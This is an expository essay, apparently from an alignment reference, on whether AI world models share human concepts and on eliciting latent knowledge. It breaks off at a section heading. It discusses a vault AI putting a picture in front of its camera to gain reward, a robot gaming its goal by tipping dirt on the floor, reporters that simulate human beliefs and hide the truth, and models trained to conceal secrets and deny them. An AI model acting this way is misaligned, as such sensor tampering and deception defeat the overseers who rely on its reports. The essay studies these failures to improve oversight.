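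Even people can have trouble understanding each other's concepts. Traditional navigators in the Pacific follow their progress between two islands by imagining how a third island moves relative to the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought the third island was an emergency refuge, although it is sometimes imaginary. The navigators had difficulty understanding the anthropologists' bird's-eye maps. Both groups had the same world, the same kind of brain and the same goal of reaching an island, but their different methods gave them different concepts. With effort, outsiders came to understand the navigators' system, so a difference in concepts need not be permanent.

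The argument from shared needs is probably right about concepts that affect what an agent can achieve, such as solid objects, paths and obstacles. It might also apply to concepts that come from human customs rather than physics. For example, an agent with no interest in religious law could need the concept of kosher food to predict what some of its customers will buy. But neither this argument nor the theorems about many goals give much reason to expect an agent to learn concepts that never affect its plans.

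### Evidence from trained networks

Researchers can test convergence by comparing the latent states of different networks. A common method is to give two networks the same inputs and check whether the same pairs of inputs have similar latent states in both. For example, the latent state for a picture of an apple may be closer to the one for a pear than to the one for a truck in both networks. The networks then match on that comparison, even if the numbers in their latent states are completely different.

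According to Quanta Magazine (2026), a few early studies of computer vision found that more powerful models seemed to have more similar representations than weaker ones. A 2021 paper called this the "Anna Karenina scenario", after the opening line of Tolstoy's novel, because successful models might all be alike. In 2024, Phillip Isola and colleagues at MIT extended the idea beyond vision with the Platonic representation hypothesis. They suggested that the representations of different AI systems become more alike as the systems become more capable, possibly converging on a shared representation of the world.

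Later work found a similar pattern in chemistry. Models that take in molecules as text, graphs or 3D structures represent small molecules similarly, and models that predict the forces between atoms become more alike as they improve.

The strength of this evidence depends on what the similarity scores measure. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* describes a 2026 study in which Maria Brbić's group revisited the Platonic hypothesis and found a more complex picture. A score is hard to interpret without a baseline for chance. Suppose two networks each list the 10 images most similar to a given picture, out of 99 others. Unrelated lists would still share about one image on average, a similarity of 10 per cent. If some feature of larger networks raised this baseline, their scores would rise even if their concepts were no more alike.

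Networks that really do share concepts may also do so for several reasons. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) compares this similarity to convergent evolution, in which sharks and dolphins developed similar bodies because both had to swim fast through water. Squid and octopuses hunt in the same water but look quite different because they have no backbone. Networks may likewise share concepts because they have similar data, architectures and training objectives, so the similarity could disappear if any of these changed.

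The post illustrates this with work by Fort and colleagues on image classifiers. Ordinary classifiers agree with people about most photographs, but changes that people barely notice can make them label a picture of an apple as a toaster. The researchers trained other classifiers to label an image consistently at several resolutions. Fooling these took changes that people could recognise, such as adding a dark outline to a cloud so that its white parts looked like snow on a mountain. Human-like concepts therefore depended on how the network processed images as well as on the images themselves.

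The example also illustrates a risk with agents that plan, because a planner searching for actions that its model rates highly can find the unusual cases where the model's concept differs from the human one. Agreement on ordinary cases is weak evidence of agreement on unusual ones. The post raises the same concern about moral concepts in language models, and suggests that more reinforcement learning after pretraining could make the problem worse. Other forum participants add that reinforcement learning trains a network on its own outputs, so, unlike pretraining on a huge shared dataset, it may reach different solutions from one run to the next.

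Most of the evidence for the Platonic hypothesis comes from networks trained on images, text or scientific data, often the same data or data that people selected. It is weak evidence about networks that learned only from reward. AlphaZero did learn human chess concepts from reward alone, but it had the same goal as human players.

Letcher and colleagues' experiment comes closer to testing different goals. They trained some MountainCar agents on positions and others on speeds, and the models extracted from the two groups were similar. However, the extraction procedure may have caused this similarity, and the two goals were closely related anyway, since a car's speed determines its next position.

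Models can keep different parts of the same scene when their goals depend on unrelated parts of it. In Vakalis's experiments, the images stayed the same, but making the target value depend on the distraction instead of the task variables was enough to change which parts the model kept.

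## Finding a human concept inside a reward-shaped model

Investigators can't count on different agents converging on human concepts, so they have to search for each concept in the model they want to understand. This task is called ontology identification, and it began as a problem about goals.

### Goals that lose their terms

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considered an agent whose goal refers to the states or objects in its own model. In his example, an agent that models the world with classical physics has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms replaces the classical one, the goal no longer assigns a value to any state, so the agent has to translate the goal into the new model's terms before it can plan.

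Designers could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, whose format does not depend on the model. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and inputs are only a proxy that the agent might manipulate.

His alternative is a map $\tau$ from the new model to the old one. It gives each new state $s'$ a probability distribution over old states $s$, and the new state's utility is the average of the old utilities:

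$$U_{\text{new}}(s') = \sum_s \tau(s \mid s')\, U_{\text{old}}(s)$$

A second map translates in the opposite direction. A program adjusts both maps until each model, once translated, predicts the other's transitions and observations as closely as possible.

De Blanc tested this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent's original model of the corridor has four positions, and its corrected model has five. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each new end to the corresponding old end and split the new middle position about evenly between the two old middle ones. The translated goal was worth 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, as a person would expect. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and noted that it would take too much computation for large models.

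The corridor is a favourable case because both models predict what the agent will see and the new model is more detailed. A reward-shaped model may be less detailed than the human description it has to match.

### Diamonds in an unfamiliar model

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes hypothetical designers who want an agent with unlimited computing power to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond is easy to define as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. The designers could still fail because they don't know what carbon is ultimately made of, which the entry calls an unknown substrate. They could also know exactly what diamond is but not how the agent's model represents it, which is an unknown representation. The cleaning robot is an example of the second problem, since people know what a broken vase is.

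The Arbital entry illustrates the problem using AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of its sensory input. Its hypotheses are programs that predict, for example, the output of a webcam. We know what the programs' final outputs mean because they have to match the webcam's signal, but there is no general rule for finding the number of diamonds in the world from a program's inner workings. The entry predicts that designers will meet this difficulty long before an AI discovers new physics, because an agent could find a more efficient way to represent diamonds much sooner.

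The entry suggests two ways to search. Designers could describe the structure they want, such as a thing bonded to four similar things, and look for a match in the model. Or they could collect labelled pictures of diamonds and look for whatever the model treats as the cause of those pictures.

A commenter objected that the difficulty comes largely from the diamond example, where people are inclined to write the goal directly in the agent's ontology. If an agent instead learned from its perceptions what "programmer" means, it could relearn the word's meaning the same way after its model of physics changed. This is a reasonable answer to that kind of change. But if the agent has to learn from the latent state of a reward-shaped model, it can succeed only if that state encodes the difference between the labelled examples.

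### When an exact map exists

Let $c(s)$ be 1 if the vase is intact in state $s$ and 0 if it is broken, and let $\phi(s)$ be the model's latent state. For simplicity, suppose the camera sees the whole room. The investigator wants a reader, a function $f$ for which $f(\phi(s)) = c(s)$ in every state. An exact reader exists if and only if, for all pairs of states,

$$\phi(s) = \phi(s') \;\Longrightarrow\; c(s) = c(s')$$

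In words, the concept must have the same value in any two states that the model merges. If the values differ, $f$ receives the same input in both states and gives the same answer, so it is wrong in at least one of them. If they never differ, the investigator can define $f(z)$ as the value $c$ has in every state with latent state $z$.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider set a stricter standard for a faithful model, which must move its latent state correctly and also never merge two states. Keeping all states separate guarantees an exact reader for every concept, but finding a single concept doesn't require it. A model can merge a red-walled room with a blue-walled one and still have an exact reader for the vase.

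When the condition fails, the best possible accuracy is

$$\sum_z P(z)\, \max_k P(c = k \mid z)$$

because the best reader gives the more likely answer for each latent state. Suppose the robot has just worked fast, which leaves the floor clean with probability 0.9 and the vase intact with probability 0.5, and take these outcomes as independent. If the latent state keeps only the condition of the floor, the vase is equally likely to be intact or broken whatever the latent state is. The best accuracy is therefore $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. More labels or a more powerful probe can't improve on this.

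If the outcomes are correlated, a reader can do slightly better. In the earlier table of four outcomes, vases survived more often when the floor stayed dirty. A reader that answered "broken" for clean floors and "intact" for dirty ones would be right 56 per cent of the time, even though it would detect only whether the floor was dirty.

Overall accuracy can hide this failure. After slow work, 99 per cent of vases are intact, so a reader that always answers "intact" is correct for 99 per cent of those jobs. If half the jobs are fast and half slow, it is correct for 74.5 per cent overall, even though it never detects a broken vase.

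The condition also doesn't limit how complicated the reader may have to be. A real network will rarely give two different images exactly the same latent state, so the condition may hold for that reason alone. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves, under mild conditions, that any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any neural network if there is no limit on the map between them. In its experiments, the match was nearly perfect even for untrained networks with random weights, and the maps also worked on new test data.

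A flexible enough search can therefore construct a concept that the network never learned, and good results on new data don't rule this out. The paper advises using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear representations, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. Investigators could also run the same search on an untrained network of the same design. If the search finds the vase there too, finding it in the trained network shows little about what the network learned from training.

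### When the concept is absent

A search always returns its best-scoring candidate, even if the model has merged intact and broken vases. Using this candidate as a goal could reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose engineers label equal numbers of fast and slow jobs and use the frequencies to build a map like de Blanc's from the latent state, which records only the floor, to the vase. The vase is intact in 73 per cent of the jobs that leave a clean floor and 83 per cent of those that leave a dirty one, because slow work leaves more dirt but breaks fewer vases. The goal "keep the vase intact" would therefore be worth 0.73 when the floor is clean and 0.83 when it is dirty, so the robot could increase its score by tipping dirt onto the floor.

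Investigators can also conclude too early that a concept is absent if they probe only some of the model's representations. DreamerV3, for example, computes a probability distribution at each step and draws a sample from it. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* reports that probes could reliably read the task's current variables from the distribution, but not from the sample, the most likely value or the recurrent part of the latent state.

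A probe can also miss information that the network uses. In one of Vakalis's experiments, a linear probe found no trace of a variable's effect over time, with an $R^2$ of about −0.03. The same source of information still improved the model's predictions by about 0.014 to 0.015 nats per token. A failed search is more convincing evidence that a concept is absent if the same kind of probe succeeds on a quantity that investigators know the network represents. Vakalis included such checks in the experiment on the hidden coefficient, where control probes scored between 0.85 and 1.0 alongside each failure.

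### When the model keeps only a combination

Suppose the robot's latent state contains a single number: one point for a clean floor plus one for an intact vase. After fast work, again with independent outcomes, the best reader for the vase gives these answers:

| Outcome | Probability | Latent state | Reader's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean floor, intact vase | 0.45 | 2 | Intact |
| Clean floor, broken vase | 0.45 | 1 | Broken |
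| Dirty floor, intact vase | 0.05 | 1 | Broken (wrong) |
| Dirty floor, broken vase | 0.05 | 0 | Broken |

The reader is right 95 per cent of the time, even though the model merges the two middle outcomes, because the floor is nearly always clean and so the total usually depends on the vase. Whenever the floor is dirty, the reader outputs "broken". If the robot moved to a building where it left half the floors dirty, the reader's accuracy would fall to 75 per cent, even if vases broke as often as before.

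This is a more dangerous result than the 50 per cent reader, because investigators would have good reason to trust it. They could test the probe on unusual combinations, such as an intact vase on a dirty floor, and compare it with a linear probe for the floor. If the latent state contains only the total, both probes must use the same direction.

The scores for Vakalis's model with a single target fit this pattern. The probe recovers the weighted sum of the four variables behind the target with an $R^2$ of 0.487. If those variables were independent and the latent state held no information about them beyond that sum, the average $R^2$ for the individual variables would be about 0.12, close to the measured 0.10. The weak score on each variable could therefore come from a representation of one combination instead of four separate, weak representations.

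### When the concept is present but its dynamics are false

Here the search can return exactly the right map and still lead to wrong conclusions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed this in an artificial model of the cart and pole. They used the true state as the latent state and added noise to the predicted transitions. Probes recovered the state perfectly at every noise level, but planning with the model earned less reward as the noise increased. Probing the current state couldn't reveal the fault because only the predicted transitions were wrong.

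*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* separates the two in trained networks, using a simulated running cheetah. A probe read the torso's current speed from real situations with an $R^2$ of 0.58 to 0.61 across the three models. The researcher then applied different actions from the same starting point in the simulator and used the probe to detect their effects on speed five steps later. The $R^2$ was 0.13 to 0.20 on latent states from the real outcomes, but fell to between −6.3 and −3.4 on the latent states that the models predicted for the same actions. An $R^2$ of 0 here would be no better than predicting no effect.

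The predicted change in the latent state pointed in nearly the right direction overall, but the component that the probe used to read speed was almost at right angles to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. A general measure of how well the models predicted their latent states could easily have missed this. Five models of another design did not show errors this severe, although their predictions were still worse than readings from the real outcomes. The cheetah models had no reward training, so the experiment shows that a model can have this fault but does not show that reward causes it.

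Adding a perfect reader for the vase to the cleaning robot's goal would not make the robot work slowly, because its model would still predict an intact vase after every job.

Arbital's two search methods could disagree here. A search based on labelled pictures would find the vase, but a search for something that breaks into pieces when it falls would not, because the model doesn't represent the vase as breaking. This disagreement would be a useful warning that the model represents the vase but not how it behaves.

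### When the concept is spread over the policy and value networks

The policy and value networks can also hold information about the vase, and each may need different facts because they do different jobs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that these needs can conflict when the two networks share early layers. If value errors dominate training, the shared features may become good for predicting value but poor for choosing actions. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that separate policy and value networks specialise in different types of information.

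Suppose the robot's policy network registers whether a vase stood on the table when the job began, because that affects the robot's route. Its value network registers whether a vase stands there now, because that affects how long the next job will take. If nobody else moves the vase, it has broken if and only if it was there at the start and is missing now. A reader could always work this out from both networks together, but not from either one alone.

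The merging condition then applies to the pair of latent states. The pair merges two situations only if both networks merge them, so an exact reader can exist for the pair even when neither network has one of its own. Investigators would therefore miss the concept if they searched each network separately. They would find it by searching both together, but might wrongly conclude that the robot has a concept of a broken vase. The reader would be combining two facts that the robot never combines. No single part of the robot would represent breakage, so investigators could not change one part and watch how the robot responds to a broken vase.

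### Whether the closest match will do

The commenter who imagined the happiness robot and the self-improving robot faced the objection that a module for predicting human behaviour should work in any ontology, because it doesn't depend on the fine details of physics. The law of comparative advantage in economics, for instance, still held after relativity replaced Newtonian mechanics. Even in an unfamiliar model, humans should be by far the best match for a description of humans, so a search for the closest match should find them.

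The commenter agreed that this would work if the model had a module that specifically had to predict human behaviour. But in a model that predicts the number of paperclips, the part that functions most like human decisions need not be a useful model of them.

For example, suppose a model predicts the output of a paperclip factory, which stops on 10 days out of 100. On 6 of these days the workers decide to stay at home, and on the other 4 there is a power cut. The model has one variable for both, "the line is stopped". If we use this variable to detect whether the workers have decided to stay at home, it is right on 96 days out of 100. But a manager can't use it to predict whether the workers would come back for higher pay, because the model doesn't distinguish their decision from a power cut, which higher pay wouldn't end. The model also doesn't represent decisions that don't affect paperclip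 output, such as how the workers vote.

The objection is stronger for an agent whose reward depends on the workers' decisions in many ways, and for everyday objects. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that once a system can reliably pick out dogs or tables, greater capability is unlikely to make those concepts more alien. It also argues that the system's concepts are likely to agree less with people's when the concepts are theoretical or invented for a particular purpose, such as a pawn in chess. The argument about everyday objects doesn't apply to a vase that the system never learned to pick out. The closest match to a human concept is good enough only if it passes tests on the decisions that people want to predict, including those that have little effect on the agent's reward.

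### Human belief models

Another approach is to model what people believe the AI has done, so that engineers can interpret people's feedback even if the AI uses different concepts. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from an experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the viewers thought it was holding the ball. If engineers knew what the viewers believed, they could treat the reward as feedback on grasping instead of on what the hand did.

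In this framework, a person's ontology is a list of features, and $\lambda(\xi)$ gives the strength of each feature in a sequence of events $\xi$. The person sees only an observation $o$, such as a video, and believes that the features have strengths $\epsilon(o)$. If the vector $R$ records how much the person likes each feature, then

$$\text{true value} = \lambda(\xi)\cdot R, \qquad \text{feedback} = \epsilon(o)\cdot R$$

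Engineers who know $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$ can try to solve for $R$ from the feedback and then calculate the true value. This fails if the person never notices an important feature. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a person evaluates computer code but overlooks its only security flaw. The feedback is then consistent with any attitude to security flaws, including liking them. Adding one piece of code with a flaw the person does notice is enough to determine the attitude, even though the person still overlooks the first one.

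Nobody has a full list of a person's features, so Lang and Forré propose using an AI's internal features, $\hat\lambda$ and $\hat\epsilon$, in their place. This works if the observations are varied enough and there is a linear map $\Psi$ for which

$$\Psi(\hat\lambda(\xi)) = \lambda(\xi) \quad \text{and} \quad \Psi(\hat\epsilon(o)) = \epsilon(o)$$

for every sequence of events and every observation. The second equation requires the AI's version of the person's beliefs to include the person's mistakes. The engineers don't have to find $\Psi$, because its existence guarantees that they can fit the feedback directly in the AI's features and get the right values. This is a real advantage over searching for each human concept separately.

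The work is theoretical, and Lang and Forré call the construction of $\hat\epsilon$ the most speculative part of their proposal. They suggest prompting a large pretrained model to think like a human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. If the evaluator's only disadvantage is missing information, the same model could be run on what the evaluator saw.

The first equation also implies the merging condition. If $\hat\lambda$ is the same for a job that breaks the vase and one that doesn't, $\Psi$ gives the same output for both, so the method can't use the features of a robot that represents only the floor. Lang and Forré assume a very capable pretrained model instead. Engineers could run such a model on the robot's camera recordings and use the model's features to work out how much the owner values the vase. They could then reward the robot for keeping the vase intact, but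 they still wouldn't know what the robot's own model predicts will happen to the vase.

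## Eliciting knowledge that a reward-shaped model may lack

To learn what the robot's own model predicts, engineers could also train the robot to answer questions. They could check its answers in easy cases, but they most need answers in cases they can't check. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows in those cases, rather than what a human observer would believe.

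### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduces the problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the building's locks and other devices. Part of the system, the predictor, uses the video so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge some of the predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system carries out the actions whose predicted video that model rates highest.

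This protects the diamond only while the video shows what is really in the room. A plan might swap the diamond for a fake, or put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the predicted video would still look perfect. Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must in some sense know about the tampering, because otherwise it couldn't predict what the camera shows afterwards. If people could ask it whether the diamond is still there, they could reject the plan without understanding how it works.

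To make this possible, engineers would add a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions in human language. The obvious way to train the reporter is on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. The engineers would hope that it then also answers correctly in situations that would fool people.

### Two reporters with the same training score

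Two kinds of reporter would do perfectly in this training. The direct translator infers from the predictor's internal state whether the diamond is there. For example, if the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the translator checks those points for a diamond. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions. People judge the training examples correctly, so both reporters give the same answers on them. But if a thief puts a convincing picture in front of the camera and takes the diamond, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe.

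If people make mistakes in the training answers, the simulator can even score better because it copies them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves versions of both points for idealised agents that choose the best policy under every possible change to their environment. If the evaluator makes mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, every such agent simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training that does not favour one equally capable agent over another may still produce a simulator.

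This second result rules out a guarantee of honesty, but an honest agent is still possible, so the paper's title is stronger than the result. The result also applies only when training feedback is based on the agent's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback instead.

Christiano and colleagues had already tried to make training favour the translator. In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels what really happened. This would rule out a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that reasons as well as anyone could with human concepts. Such a reporter would still miss an attack that relied on physics nobody understands.

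They also considered penalising reporters for using a lot of computation. The simulator has to infer a person's whole view of the situation, whereas the translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. But with a large enough predictor, looking up the answer could take more computation than imitating a person. They found a possible counterexample to each of their proposals, but thought some of the proposals were worth pursuing. In 2021, Christiano estimated perhaps a 50 per cent chance that a solution exists for even the worst case.

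### When the predictor uses other concepts

Translation may be difficult even if training favours the translator. Christiano and colleagues discuss letting people adopt whichever model of the world predicts best, but say that in the worst case this model may "simply throw away all of those familiar nodes", such as "diamond" and "robber". They also admit they can't say precisely what a correct translation should do, or why one should exist.

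In one of their examples, an AI makes long-term predictions about society from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread, without referring to what individuals believe or want. They expect that someone could still translate these principles into predictions about individuals. They worry more about a messier mismatch, in which the AI's thinking contains nothing that people would recognise as a concept.

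They do describe what a correct reporter should answer in some of these cases. Suppose an AI describes the world as constantly changing fields, and someone asks whether a chair is the same one as a minute ago. The reporter should answer yes if nothing has happened to the chair, even though the AI has no concept of a lasting object. If someone has replaced the chair with an identical one, the reporter should not say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. Similarly, if people believe that bad air, or miasma, causes flu, and ten guests catch flu at a party, the reporter should answer that miasma was present, but not if someone poisoned the guests.

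These answers depend on the cause of what people see, so the model must distinguish an undisturbed chair from a replacement, in whatever terms it uses. A model trained to predict video might make this distinction in unfamiliar terms, but one trained for reward might not make it at all.

### The premise that the predictor knows

The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues wrote their report, later offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for ELK strategies. It limited the goal to straightforward questions whose right answer is "unambiguous and known by the model".

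It is reasonable to assume that a predictor trained on video knows whether a theft has occurred. Christiano and colleagues list signs that together strongly suggest a model knows a fact: the fact affects the loss, some feature of the model's computation tracks the fact, and this tracking is why the model's loss is lower. A theft usually changes some later frame of video, so a predictor that failed to track thefts would make errors.

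Even a video predictor can lack the answer, though. If a picture permanently blocks the camera's view, nothing behind it affects any later frame, so the predictor could stop tracking the diamond without making any prediction errors.

In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues write that the problem carries over almost unchanged to reinforcement-learning agents that have acquired knowledge useful for achieving a low loss. This condition is much harder to meet when the loss depends only on reward.

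### A reward paid on the camera image

Suppose the vault's AI earns 1 point for every hour in which the camera image shows a diamond, and engineers train its model only to predict rewards, values and the AI's own choices. The figures are invented, and any claim about what this model has to represent is an inference from the theory of value equivalence, not an experimental result.

Compare two situations. In one, the real diamond is in view of a working camera. In the other, the diamond is gone and the camera is pointed at a picture of it. If the door is unlocked, a thief has a 10 per cent chance of taking a real diamond each hour, but nobody ever takes the picture. With a discount factor of 0.9 per hour, the values are:

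| | Door always locked | Door always unlocked |
|---|---|---|
| Real diamond | 10 | 5.26 |
| Picture of a diamond | 10 | 10 |

If locking the door carries no penalty, the system can keep it locked in both situations and earn the maximum reward. A model that treats the two situations as the same would predict every reward correctly and always choose an optimal action. It needs to represent that the camera shows a diamond, but not whether the diamond is there.

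Now suppose the system loses 0.1 points for each hour it keeps the door locked, which lowers both values in the first column to 9. The system should still lock the door for a real diamond but leave it unlocked for a picture. Training now favours a model that distinguishes a diamond from a picture, because a system that always locks the door loses 1 point of value whenever it guards a picture.

Even then, the model may only represent whether the object on camera needs guarding. A diamond bolted too firmly to its pedestal to be stolen would fall into the same category as the picture. An investigator who took "doesn't need guarding" to mean "missing" would wrongly conclude that the bolted diamond was gone.

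The system might also create the second situation itself. If putting up the picture loses it 0.5 points once, it can then leave the door unlocked, for a total value of 9.5 instead of 9. To find this plan by looking ahead, the system needs a model that predicts that a theft would change the image without the picture but not with it. A system that plans to tamper therefore needs to distinguish the diamond from its image, at least while it is choosing the plan. This is encouraging, because planned tampering is the case that worried Christiano and colleagues most.

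However, the system could also discover tampering by accident. Suppose it happened to put up the picture during training and earned more reward than usual, which reinforced the action. The policy could learn to repeat this without predicting a theft, so there would be no plan for a reporter to describe.

A planning system may also lose track of the diamond after it tampers with the camera. Once the camera is pointed at a picture, a theft no longer affects reward, so the model can represent a vault with the diamond and an empty vault as the same state. It may then contain no information about whether the diamond is still there. But it is still useful for the model to represent whether the camera is pointed at a picture, because that determines whether the system should lock the door.

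People who only need a warning could therefore ask about the camera instead of the diamond. This fits the aim of Christiano and colleagues, who want a reporter to distinguish the normal explanation for a good-looking video from all others but don't need it to describe in detail what happened instead.

The distinction may also matter to the system if a later reward depends on it. Suppose the owner will collect the diamond in 30 days and pay a bonus if it is real. With a discount factor of 0.999 per hour, the bonus keeps about 49 per cent of its value, so the real diamond is clearly worth more than the picture. With a factor of 0.9, the bonus is multiplied by about $10^{-33}$, and training on value would do almost nothing to make the model separate the two.

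Friedl and colleagues prove a more optimistic result, that a sufficiently capable agent's best guess about a variable will always be correct. They assume that the agent's observations are enough to determine the answer, and that its utility depends on the world in a suitable way. "Capable" here means close to optimal under every possible change to the environment. An agent that had to cope with new locks, new cameras and new kinds of thief would have much more reason to distinguish a diamond from a picture of one than an agent trained in a single, unchanging vault.

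### Absent, implicit and unreported knowledge

An unsatisfactory answer from a reporter doesn't show whether the knowledge is absent, implicit in the system's behaviour, or present in the model but unreported. The correct answer differs in each case.

If the model represents the real diamond and a picture of it in the same way, it lacks the knowledge, and there is no direct translator for training to find. The correct answer to "Is the diamond there?" is then that the model doesn't distinguish the two. A reporter that can only answer yes or no can't give this answer, and will probably learn to answer yes whenever the camera shows a diamond, which works in ordinary training examples. Penalising the reporter's computation wouldn't help, because the model never computed where the diamond was, so the reporter has nothing to look up.

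Letting the reporter give probabilities would help only partly. If 98 of every 100 training situations with this latent state contained a real diamond, the reporter could learn to answer "98 per cent". That answer would be correct for the training data, but it would not change even if the system started putting up pictures every day.

Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the value that the agent's own model makes most probable. They assume that the model contains the variable in question, as this definition requires. They acknowledge that it is unclear what would count as an honest answer if nothing in the model corresponds to the variable, and that this may make ELK hard even to define for some advanced systems.

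Engineers may be able to detect missing knowledge during training by including cases in which the image still shows a diamond but the list of actions makes the tampering obvious to a person. If the reporter has access only to the model's latent state and can't learn to answer these cases correctly, the model probably doesn't distinguish them from cases without tampering. This test fails if the reporter also receives the list of actions, because it could then recognise the tampering without the model's help.

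Implicit knowledge is knowledge that someone could calculate from the system's choices or values, as in the earlier test with two buttons, although no single latent state contains it. Suppose the system receives the penalty for locking the door as an input, and the engineers gradually raise it until the system stops locking the door. With a real diamond and the figures above, an optimal system would stop at about 0.47 points per hour. If the risk of theft were 5 per cent per hour instead of 10, it would stop at about 0.31, so the engineers could infer the risk from the penalty at which it stops.

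Whether the system knows the risk depends on the theory of belief. Friedl and colleagues explain that representationalist theories identify beliefs with internal representations, while dispositionalist theories define them by how they correspond to behaviour. On a dispositionalist theory, the system believes that the risk is 10 per cent. In practice, a correct reporter should answer that the system's choices imply a risk of 10 per cent, so that nobody looks for a part of the network that stores this figure. A reporter that reads only one latent state may be unable to give this answer, because it would need to compare the system's choices across many costs.

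Knowledge is unreported when part of the network tracks a fact that the network's answers omit or contradict. Here the reporter should give the model's own best estimate, even if it is false. Friedl and colleagues compare a mistaken agent to a football referee who believes that the linesmen have taken bribes. When they correctly report that a goal was onside, he ignores them and disallows it, so his decision is honest but wrong. Similarly, if the vault's model falsely predicts that the lock will stop every thief, an honest reporter will repeat that prediction.

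### Experiments with planted knowledge

Most experiments on ELK study knowledge that a model has but does not report. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, for example, the model learned to accept a sum in Bob's prompts only if its first digit was one too high. The researchers fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 quirky models.

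They then tested whether linear probes could recover the correct answer from the models' latent states, regardless of what the models output. In the hardest test, they trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true example higher than a randomly chosen false one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

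The best type of probe scored 0.79, closing about 75 per cent of the gap between probes trained to predict Bob's answers (0.53) and probes trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts (0.87). In the test without harder questions, it closed 89 per cent of the gap.

Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, but those on later layers sometimes followed Bob's false answers. An investigator who chose the wrong layer could therefore mistake the model's upcoming output for its knowledge.

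Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that could give a warning without providing the correct answer. They fitted it to the probes' outputs on Alice's easy questions so that it would flag unusual patterns. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95, although it was fitted without any of Bob's questions.

More recent work has studied models that conceal a particular fact. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt, so the model had to infer it from the hints it learned to give. Later that year, in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, they added a model that follows an encoded instruction but refuses to reveal it, and another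 that gives advice assuming the user is a man, or in another version a woman, while denying that it knows the user's gender.

In this second study, a smaller language model acted as an auditor and tried to guess the secret from the output of various techniques. The most effective techniques used prefilling, which means writing the start of the audited model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and letting it continue. Techniques that read the audited model's internal states also helped, but less.

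Prefilling probably works because training taught these models to refuse to state the secret while still using it. A language model will complete a prefilled sentence whether or not it has a secret, so a fluent completion is not evidence that one exists.

The researchers first checked that each model had learned its secret. The original models scored at or near chance on tasks that required the secret, while the trained ones scored about as well as an original model given the secret in its prompt. Without this check, a failure could mean either that the technique didn't work or that there was nothing to find. But because every trained model knew its secret, the study can't show what the techniques would produce if the knowledge were absent.

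The quirky models have the same limitation. Mallen and colleagues trained them on both correct and false answers, and state that ELK assumes a knowledgeable AI whose behaviour people can't trust. They contrast this with earlier work by Roger and colleagues, who trained models on proxies for an outcome and tested whether probes could predict the outcome itself, without first training the models on the correct answers. That setup is closer to a reward based on a camera image.

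Work from 2026 still focuses on knowledge that a model has. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within the model, with access to the model's latent states, to reveal what the model knows. *MechELK* (2026) includes quirky models trained to give incorrect answers while retaining the correct ones, but it also measures false positives, cases where the method detects latent knowledge that isn't there. Any method for reward-shaped models would need a similar measure.

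Language models are also poorly suited to studying missing concepts, because they seem to keep most of the human concepts they learn in pretraining. For a better test, researchers could train two agents from scratch in a simulated vault, where only the second agent loses reward for locking the door. The first agent might still distinguish a diamond from a picture, so the researchers would have to train probes on the simulator's true labels to confirm that it doesn't. They could then ask both agents' reporters whether the diamond was there. A good elicitation method should give correct answers for the second agent and report that the first agent's model does not distinguish a diamond from a picture.

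## Auditing an agent whose model is wrong outside its goals

An auditor can test a model's predictions by comparing its rollouts with what really happens, without questioning the agent. A mismatch could mean that the model predicted badly, that it never represented the quantity in question, or that the auditor's probe can't read that quantity. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, August 2026) describes an audit that checks the representation and the probe before evaluating the predictions.

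### The steps of the audit

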